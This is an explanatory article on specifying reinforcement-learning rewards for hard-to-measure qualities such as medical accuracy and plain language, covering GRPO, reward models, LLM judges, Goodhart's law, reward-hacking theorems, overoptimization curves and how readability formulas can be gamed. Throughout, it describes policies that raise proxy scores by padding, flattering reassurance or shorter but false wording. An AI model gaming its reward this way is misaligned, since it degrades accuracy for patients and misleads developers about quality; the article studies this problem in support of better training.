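# Specifying reward functions for attributes that are hard to measure, such as medical accuracy and appropriate language complexity

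## What makes an attribute hard to reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a large language model by scoring its outputs with a reward function and making high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward function is easy to write for tasks such as arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. But qualities such as medical accuracy or language that suits the reader have no direct measure, so the designer has to reward something measurable in their place.

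Suppose a patient asks a model, "Is my blood pressure of 150/95 dangerous?" The model might reply, "A sustained reading of 150/95 mmHg constitutes hypertension and elevates long-term cardiovascular risk, although it rarely necessitates emergency treatment in the absence of acute symptoms. Confirmation by repeated out-of-office measurement is advisable." Or it might reply, "No, that's fine. Blood pressure goes up and down all day. You only need to worry if the top number goes over 180."

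The first reply is accurate but hard to read. The second is easy to read but wrong, because blood pressure that stays at 150/95 raises the risk of stroke and heart disease over the years. A designer who scores the accurate reply 0.7 and the plain one 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, has decided how much accuracy matters relative to plainness, and neither medicine nor linguistics determines that weighting. A reply that was both accurate and plain would deserve a higher score than either, but the designer has to score the replies that the model actually writes.

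### How a reward trains a language model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it works as a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A reward function can score each token or each step of reasoning. The simplest kind gives a single number, R(x, y), to the complete response y to a prompt x, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average of that number. If a five-sentence health answer gets 0.4, the designer can't tell from the score which sentence lowered it.

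Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning such numbers into changes in the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used it for its reasoning models, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and the reward function scored all of them. The algorithm then computed an "advantage" for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

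An answer that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, so the update makes its tokens more likely. Tokens in below-average answers become less likely. Other terms in the formula limit the size of each update and keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

Comparing rewards within the group causes problems when the scores are rough. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the absolute size of a gap also drops out. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 have advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two answers with rewards of 0.61 and 0.59. If the second gap is grading noise, training reinforces it as strongly as a real difference. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, therefore includes a screening test that compares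 the spread of scores between answers with the grader's noise. Passing the test shows only that the signal is steady, and the report relies on calibration against specialists to check whether it matches what experts want.

Rewards usually come from one of three places. The cleanest is a mechanical check, which gives a "verifiable reward". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, defines this as a reward for which a program, not another neural network, checks whether the answer is right. DeepSeek-AI had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution, and ran the model's code against prepared tests. It also added a reward for correct formatting, with equal weight. Trained with rewards of this kind and no human-written solutions to imitate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9%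 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Where no such check exists, developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. Raters see two answers to a prompt and pick one. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on these methods, gives the statistical formula behind most reward models, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

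Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% when A scores one point higher and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so if most raters prefer the reassuring reply about 150/95, a reward model that scores it higher fits their choices, whether or not the reply is accurate.

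Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this weakness to the method's origins. Its optimization techniques were developed in control engineering, where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward and success is clearly defined. Human preferences change over time and don't come with a clear definition of success.

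The remaining source is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, *Nature*, 2025) includes one such instruction. The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt, then compare two assistants' answers with it, correct any mistakes, and consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. Because the judge grades against its own answer, a judge that has the wrong threshold for high blood pressure will mark down a reply that gives the right one.

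Developers can also combine these sources. DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model for helpfulness on the judge's verdicts instead of human choices. It had the judge compare each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled, discarded pairs where the result was close, and kept 66,000 pairs.

### The attribute and its stand-in

The target attribute is the quality a designer wants, such as accuracy. A proxy reward is computed from something measurable that stands in for that quality. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correctness and format, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the next model's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek-AI added a proxy reward equal to the proportion of words in the desired language. This proxy made sense because language mixing was one of the faults, but it would also give the full reward to the dense reply about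 blood pressure, since every word of that reply is English. Training can increase a proxy reward while the target attribute fails to improve or gets worse, which is known as reward hacking.

Psychologists faced the problem of stand-ins long before language models existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence should support a psychological test before it is published. The committee introduced the term construct validity, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) then explained at length. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that psychologists assume people have and expect test results to reflect. An employer who uses a block-stacking test to pick workers doesn't need the idea, because the employer cares only whether the score predicts good work and can check that directly.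 Construct validity matters when no available measure fully defines the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of hunger, which a researcher can measure by the hours since an animal last ate. Someone who defines hunger as the need of the body's tissues will not accept that measure, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

Cronbach and Meehl propose validating a measure that has no definitive criterion by testing a pattern of predictions. In their invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. That result alone could mean the test measures anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation because the test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, as one would expect it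 to if it measured ambition. A score for plain language needs the same kind of support. It should rise when readers understand more, not merely when an answer sounds reassuring.

Machine learning has taken up this discipline unevenly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. This finding is relevant to rewards too, because reward models and evaluation metrics perform the same task of assessing the quality of outputs, as Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. Gehrmann adds that the two are studied by mostly separate research communities, which repeat each other's mistakes. The stakes are higher for rewards because an invalid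 reward changes the model, whereas an invalid benchmark misinforms the people who read it.

### Six sources of difficulty

Six separate features make an attribute resist measurement. Medical accuracy and suitable language have all of them, though in different degrees.

A reward function can't measure medical accuracy or appropriate language complexity from the text alone, because accuracy depends on the facts and appropriate complexity depends on the reader. A sentence that puts the threshold for worrying blood pressure at 180 has the same length, grammar and tone as one that puts it at 140. A program can count the syllables in "hypertension", but it cannot observe whether a particular patient knows the word.

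Medical accuracy and appropriate language complexity both depend on who is asking. For most adults, a blood pressure of 150/95 calls for a repeat reading and an appointment. Late in pregnancy, the same reading can be a sign of pre-eclampsia and needs prompt attention, so a reply that is accurate for one patient can endanger another. Similarly, a dense reply that would suit a nurse may be too hard for a patient to follow. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used LLM judges to train models on medical questions. They found that one fixed list of criteria for every question did worse than criteria written for each question, and they attribute the gap to requirements and typical mistakes that a general list misses.

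Some attributes are hard to reward because judging them takes expertise. Lambert gives the usual argument for training on preferences, that people can pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. This holds for Lambert's example, a short poem about a goldfish, but not for the two blood-pressure replies if the rater doesn't know what counts as high. LLM judges have a similar weakness. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with a judge that gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10, and it scored 23.9% on held-out questions from HealthBench, a test graded against criteria written by physicians. A model trained with a judge that could compare each answer with a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model scored 31.7%. Language complexity needs a different sort of expert. The best judge of whether a patient can follow the reply may be a patient, because a cardiologist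 has read "hypertension" so often that it no longer looks like a technical term.

An attribute is hard to reward when the consequences that would show whether a response was good appear late or never. A patient who believes an inaccurate medical answer may or may not have a stroke fifteen years later, and no one will connect it with the chat. Misunderstanding is even harder to detect, because readers who misread an answer seldom report it. Without outcomes, designers rely on expert intuition about which features matter, and that intuition can be wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from business, where outcomes can be observed, that compared scores on separate quality dimensions with the rate at which customers went on to buy. Some dimensions tracked purchases closely, and others had almost no relation to them. Agreement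 among graders is not enough to identify the features that matter, because graders can agree closely about a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

People also disagree about what an attribute means. Of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. The meaning of "plain language" is also contested. It can mean using short words, putting few ideas in each sentence, or getting the reader to act correctly, and a text can do well on one of these and badly on another. People agree more about what counts as medically accurate, but they still dispute some cases. American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above and European ones as 140/90 or above, so two competent doctors can disagree about an answer that calls 135/85 high. They may also disagree about whether a reply that never mentions a repeat reading is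 inaccurate or only incomplete.

Finally, some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose two health answers each make ten claims and get nine right. One gives the wrong year for when doctors began to use the blood pressure cuff, and the other tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday to seek care. A reward based on the fraction of claims that are correct gives both 0.9. Language errors also vary in harm, though less dramatically. A hard word may do much more harm in the sentence about when to call an ambulance than in a background sentence. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity in a reward, but that principle doesn't determine how much more weight correctness should get.

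A question such as "What is 17 × 23?" has none of these problems. The answer, 391, appears in the response itself and is the same for everyone who asks. A program can check it immediately, nobody disputes what "correct" means, and a designer loses nothing by giving every wrong answer a reward of zero. The reasoning behind a mathematical answer is harder to reward, because an answer key doesn't show whether it is sound. Pan and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right result through faulty reasoning, and rewarding the result then reinforces the faults.

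### Costly to check, or not clearly defined

The six features call for different remedies, so a designer has to know which kind of problem an attribute poses. Some attributes are well defined but slow to check. A competent person with time and access to the literature can find out whether a sustained blood pressure of 150/95 raises the risk of stroke, but training produces too many answers to check this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, more than five million in all. A physician who spent one minute on each would need about 44 working years. The remedies reduce the expert time needed per answer. They include reference answers that experts write once, automatic checks against trusted sources, and quick scores that specialists audit on a sample.

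Other attributes are not clearly defined, and more expert hours do not help with these. If one grader takes "plain" to mean short words and another takes it to mean that the reader knows what to do next, a thousand more ratings will produce a stable average of two different things. The remedy is to decide what to measure. *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training with LLM judges, similarly argues that a prompt as broad as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that any grading criteria either miss most of them or become too vague for judges to apply consistently. It proposes narrowing the question until the criteria can refer to something definite.

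Giving graders who disagree extra time, the relevant sources and each other's reasons distinguishes attributes that are hard to check from those that are undefined. If the graders then agree, the attribute was hard to check. If they still disagree, they probably have different attributes in mind. Medical accuracy is mostly hard to check rather than undefined, though the patient's own word "dangerous" is vague, since it could mean dangerous tonight or over twenty years. Suitable complexity is undefined at first, because "Is this reply plain?" has no settled answer. It becomes checkable when the question is more specific, such as "After one reading, would an adult with no medical training know whether to see a doctor this week?" Answering that takes a group of readers and some money.

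Definitions can also improve along with the instruments. Cronbach and Meehl recall that temperature began as the vague idea that some things feel hotter than others. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why. Today, if a person disagrees with the thermometer, we consider the person wrong.

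## Why does training push a rough measure away from its target?

Using a score as a reward changes the text being scored, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. Even if the score correlates well with accuracy on ordinary text, that correlation may not hold for the text the model produces after training.

A reward function might use length as a measure of accuracy. Among ordinary health answers, longer ones tend to be more accurate, because a writer who knows the subject includes thresholds and exceptions that a careless writer leaves out. A policy rewarded for longer answers may start by adding these details too, which improves its accuracy. But it gets the same reward for repeating its advice or adding a paragraph on the history of the blood pressure cuff. Once it has no useful details left to add, it can increase its reward only by padding its answers.

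### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it for control. People now use Goodhart's law more loosely, to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

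Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the target attribute plus random error, the top-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky. For example, when an LLM judge marks 16 health answers for accuracy and makes some random errors, the answer with the highest mark is probably less accurate than its mark suggests. If both accuracy and error follow a normal distribution, the expected shortfall has a simple formula:

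expected accuracy above average = (score above average) × Var(accuracy) / (Var(accuracy) + Var(error))

When answer quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. The noise therefore reduces the improvement from optimization but doesn't make the answers worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest kind of error to correct because a designer who knows how noisy the score is can discount high scores accordingly.

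How much damage the errors do depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage, but errors with a heavier tail than the attribute can do a lot. The measure and the goal may then be negatively correlated among the highest scores. A judge that is usually slightly off but occasionally gives full marks to a fluent fabrication could have errors of this type.

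Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization produces text unlike the text the designer used to check the measure. Cutting sentences from 30 words to 15 usually makes medical advice easier to follow, but cutting them to four removes words like "unless" and "because" that show how the parts of the advice relate. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The measure may be a simplification that fits only the observed range, as a straight line can fit the middle of a curve. Or the relationship between the measure and its target may change past some point, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.

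Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure without affecting whatever made it correlate with the goal. Accurate health answers often cite guidelines because careful writers look things up, but training a model to add citations doesn't make it look anything up. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar case in which developers optimized a model's prompt instead of the model. One prompt change raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

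Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, a supplement seller who learns which websites an accuracy checker trusts could plant false claims on them. Manheim and Garrabrant also put incentives that backfire in this category, such as the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras. In training, as with the bounty, the reward itself creates the incentive to exploit the measure.

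### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is immune to these failures. They compare the proxy reward with a "true reward", an imagined function that scores the target attribute perfectly. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

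J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ would then raise the proxy reward but lower the quality the designer wants. The reward functions are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because any plan that scores higher than another under this proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

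The guarantee no longer holds once the example includes chance. One policy always cleans just the attic, which earns 1 point from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. On average, it earns 0.9 from the proxy but is worth 1.8 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues studied stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability. They prove that, over all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which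 it rises fastest as those weights change. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Language models are stochastic policies, and training changes their probabilities in small steps.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent hacking, because that set still leaves room for steps in every direction. But for almost any finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition for this. The finite-list result applies to a developer choosing among five finished models, but not to one training a model by small updates.

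This theorem doesn't predict that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy can be hackable even if training would never find the policies that make it so, or if the loss of quality is trivial. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are mostly harmless because optimization is unlikely to find them. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers the definition too restrictive, and argues that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the goal.

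The theorem rules out a proxy that is imperfect yet safe under unlimited optimization. Even a proxy that correlates highly with expert ratings isn't safe in this sense, because it can still disagree with them about some policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

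### Effort moves to whatever earns the reward

Limited space is a reason to expect training to move toward the bad policies, though the theorem itself gives none. A health answer can only be so long, so space used for one thing is not available for another.

In a simple example, a model has 10 units of effort to split between completeness (c), covering what the patient needs to know, and precision (p), getting each statement right. The true value of the answer is √c + √p, so the two matter equally, and each extra unit of effort on either adds less than the one before. The reward is √c, so it counts only completeness.

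| Completeness (c) | Precision (p) | Proxy reward, √c | True value, √c + √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from 3/7 to 5/5 improves both the proxy and the true value. After that, each added unit lowers precision more than it raises completeness. The last unit raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84. A designer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement throughout the table.

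Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about incomplete proxies in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, and the optimizer raises the proxy as far as those resources allow. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

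Whether that is a disaster depends on two more assumptions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each additional amount of an attribute brings less benefit. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Under these assumptions, optimization eventually drives the true value below any given level, whatever algorithm is used. In the table, the damage stops at 3.16 because precision can't fall below zero. The value of a medical answer can fall further, since telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday is much worse than telling them nothing.

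Economists had reached a related result about human workers three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and teach only the basic skills that the tests covered.

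To analyze such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any bonus, and that a worker can move attention freely between tasks because how burdensome the work is depends only on the total attention given. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. A job done with no care at all is worthless. The best contract of the type they study then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, because any such bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to speed. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

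The result depends on the tasks competing for attention. When work on one task makes another easier, a bonus for the measured task becomes more attractive. For example, if a model learns to check a guideline before answering, its answers might become both more complete and more precise, in which case a reward for completeness would improve both qualities.

The comparison with contractors is loose because a language model earns no wage. But a model that has learned from well-written text already has some precision without having been rewarded for it, and a strong reward for completeness can train that precision away.

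The fixed budget is the assumption most open to doubt, because training can also make a model better at everything. Suppose the budget grows from 10 units to 16 while the split moves from 5/5 to 12/4. The true value rises from 4.47 to 5.46, even though precision falls from 5 units to 4. An even split of the 16 units would have given 5.66. A model can therefore improve overall while an unrewarded attribute gets worse, and an average score won't show that decline.

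### The over-optimization curve

Tracking this rise and fall in a real language model takes far more trusted ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

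They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the policy itself. The other method was reinforcement learning, which does change the policy. To measure how far either method had moved the outputs, the researchers used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(P_new(y) / P_old(y)) over answers y from the optimized policy

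Here P_new(y) and P_old(y) are the probabilities of an answer after and before optimization. If nothing has changed, the divergence is 0, and it grows as the optimized policy favors answers that the original would rarely have written. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, the researchers plotted the gold score R against its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the curves:

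Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α represents the early benefit of optimizing and β the damage that builds up later. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

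They attribute the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since ordinary noise can't make the gold score fall. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence during training. The penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, because at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

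The gold model imitates human raters, so the experiment can't detect the raters' own errors, a major limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters prefer the reassuring reply about a blood pressure of 150/95, the gold score rises as the policy learns to reassure people.

Later work found the same pattern in newer methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

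Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits how far a designer can optimize a proxy reward. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. In their theory, the KL divergence a designer should allow grows only with the logarithm of M. They tested this by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, and they leave policy training and human preferences for future work.

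### When mild optimization helps

A developer might object that all of this applies only to extreme cases, and that companies routinely train on imperfect rewards and generally get better models. The evidence partly supports this. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell, and Skalse and colleagues grant that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

In theory, more optimization can also steadily improve the true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n and similar ways of selecting answers. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Reward hacking is only one of these four outcomes,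 although the theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

Mild optimization helps when the proxy's errors don't favor bad answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Independent, normally distributed noise slows progress without reversing it. An error that favors confident reassurance is more dangerous, even if it is small on average, because training shifts the model toward answers whose scores the error inflates.

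It also helps to reward the attribute most worth improving at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy built from the attributes with the most to gain will raise the true value, as long as the changes are small and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. In the effort example, rewarding completeness is right at 3/7 but wrong after 5/5, where the designer should switch to rewarding precision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the proxy repeatedly as the balance shifts.

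Some errors in a reward can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that, with a common family of training algorithms, a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs. "Ask your doctor" is a mediocre answer to almost any health question, and a perfectly accurate reward would give it a middling score. A proxy that wrongly scores it as worthless can get the policy to good answers sooner.

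A designer can't tell from the proxy score alone when to stop, because it rises both before and after the true score peaks. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, criticize the common assumption that a model is improving as long as its reward rises. They note that reward models often match at most 60–75% of human choices on pairs held back from training. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the peak, but it needs both true and proxy scores for a sample of answers. For medical accuracy, the nearest substitute for true scores is a reference score, which designers trust more than the proxy and use only for checking, never for training. Physicians could grade a few hundred answers from each stage of training, and the designer could stop when the grades level off, even if the proxy score is still rising.

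## Can a readability formula serve as the reward for plain language?

Readability formulas are the cheapest way to score plain language, and several research groups have used them as rewards. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL), which estimates the US school grade a person needs to have reached to read a text:

FKGL = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

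The formula uses only average sentence length and average word length. A text with 1.5 syllables per word scores at grade 6 if its sentences average 10 words. With 1.3 syllables per word, the sentences can average 16 words.

### Origin and appeal

*Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces the formula to Rudolf Flesch's 1943 doctoral dissertation. Flesch used a standard reading test for grades 3 to 7 and predicted the grade of the children who could answer at least 75% of the questions about a passage. A 1948 revision introduced the two measurements the formula still uses. The current weights date from 1975, when a team led by J. Peter Kincaid refitted them for the US Navy. The team gave 531 Navy personnel at four technical schools a general reading test and tested how well they understood 18 passages from Navy training manuals.

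People wrote all of these passages, mostly without errors. In such texts, short words and short sentences tend to accompany simple content. This may not hold for text that a model writes to get a low score.

The formula still has advantages as a reward. A program can score each of the millions of answers that training produces with very little computation. The same text always gets the same score, so training has no grading noise to amplify. A designer can also see exactly why a text scored as it did, which is rarely possible with a reward model.

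The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient materials at a sixth-grade level or lower, but prominent sources often publish at a high school or college level (Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues, 2024, *Health Text Simplification*). *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 54% of US adults read at or below the sixth-grade level. If a model answers patients at a grade 12 level, rewarding lower grade levels will probably help at first.

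### Four sentences about stroke

Suppose a model writes four versions of a statement about blood pressure and stroke.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension increases the risk of stroke. | 6 | 1 | 11 | 8.4 |
| Hypertension. It ups the risk. Of stroke. | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2.2 |
| High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. | 8 | 1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| High blood pressure cuts the risk of stroke. | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |

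The second version keeps "hypertension" and breaks the grammar, but its score is six grades lower than the first. The third is a real improvement because it replaces "hypertension" with words that most patients know, yet the formula rates it slightly worse than the second version's fragments. The fourth is false but gets the best score, because "cuts" has one syllable and "raises" has two.

If the reward is the negative of the grade, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about −1.70, +0.42, +0.39 and +0.89. The false sentence gets more than twice the advantage of the true, plain one.

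That result depends on the choice of verbs. If the true sentence had used "lifts" and the false one "reduces", the true one would have scored better. The formula does not measure truth, so swapping verbs at random should, on average, favor neither true nor false sentences.

Qualifications are a more systematic problem because they nearly always add length. "This drug is safe" scores −2.2, and "This drug is safe unless you are pregnant" scores 2.3. A reward for low grade levels therefore discourages the conditions and exceptions that keep medical advice accurate.

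### Lowering the score without simplifying

Tanprasert and Kauchak measured how far crude edits could lower FKGL. They edited between 10% and 100% of the sentences in the output of five text simplification systems on news articles. They tested six edits: inserting a period at a random point, inserting the word "the", replacing the longest word with "the", replacing a random word with a period, replacing a random word with "the", and both inserting a random period and replacing the longest word. They ran each edit 100 times and averaged the results.

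The output of one system, Dress-Ls, had an FKGL of 5.02 before any edits. Inserting a random period in every sentence lowered it to 1.42, and replacing the longest word lowered it to 3.62. The combined edit lowered it to 0.16, below first grade, though the text had lost its longest words and much of its grammar. Inserting "the" everywhere raised the grade from 5.02 to 5.19 because it made the sentences longer.

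Other automatic scores were weak at detecting these edits. SARI, a standard score for simplification, compares a system's output with both the original text and simplifications that people wrote. It fell only from 0.363 to 0.360 after the combined edit. BLEU, which measures overlap with the human versions, fell more clearly, from 0.237 to 0.171. But inserting a random period in only 10% of the sentences was enough to move Dress-Ls ahead of the system with the best FKGL, and it lowered the BLEU score of Dress-Ls by only about 0.004.

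The experiment shows that these edits can improve the score, but the researchers made them themselves, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn them in training. A fluent language model rarely puts a period in the middle of a phrase, and the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model discourages it from learning to. A trained model is more likely to learn edits that read well, such as leaving out information. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend that researchers stop using FKGL to compare systems and instead report average sentence length and syllables per word separately. A designer could also track these two numbers during training to see which one the model is changing.

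### TESLEA, an early medical case

Phatak, Savage and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)*, included FKGL in a reward for simplifying medical text. They used data from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence and publishes a plain-language summary with each technical abstract. They trained a model on 3,568 pairs of abstracts and summaries and tested it on 480 more.

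The reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

- **Relevance.** A separate program turned the model's text and the human summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the reward was the similarity between the two lists.
- **Grade level.** This part was the relative difference between the FKGL of the human summary and that of the model's text.
- **Common words.** This part compared how common the words were that the model added with how common the words were that it removed.

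For each abstract, the model wrote one version by always choosing the most probable next word and another by sampling each word according to its probability. Training made the sampled version more likely if it earned more reward than the first, and less likely otherwise. A second term in the training objective trained the model to imitate the human summaries.

The trained model's text had an average FKGL of 11.84, compared with 14.42 for the technical abstracts and 13.11 for the human summaries. By this measure, the model wrote more plainly than the people it had learned from. Phatak and colleagues acknowledge that FKGL may have fallen because the reward included it. An earlier system had reached 11.97 without reinforcement learning, by penalizing technical words during ordinary training. Phatak and colleagues' paper gives the formula's weights as 0.38 and 1.8, which must be misprints, because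 with those weights and two syllables per word, the abstracts would need about 70 words per sentence to score 14.42.

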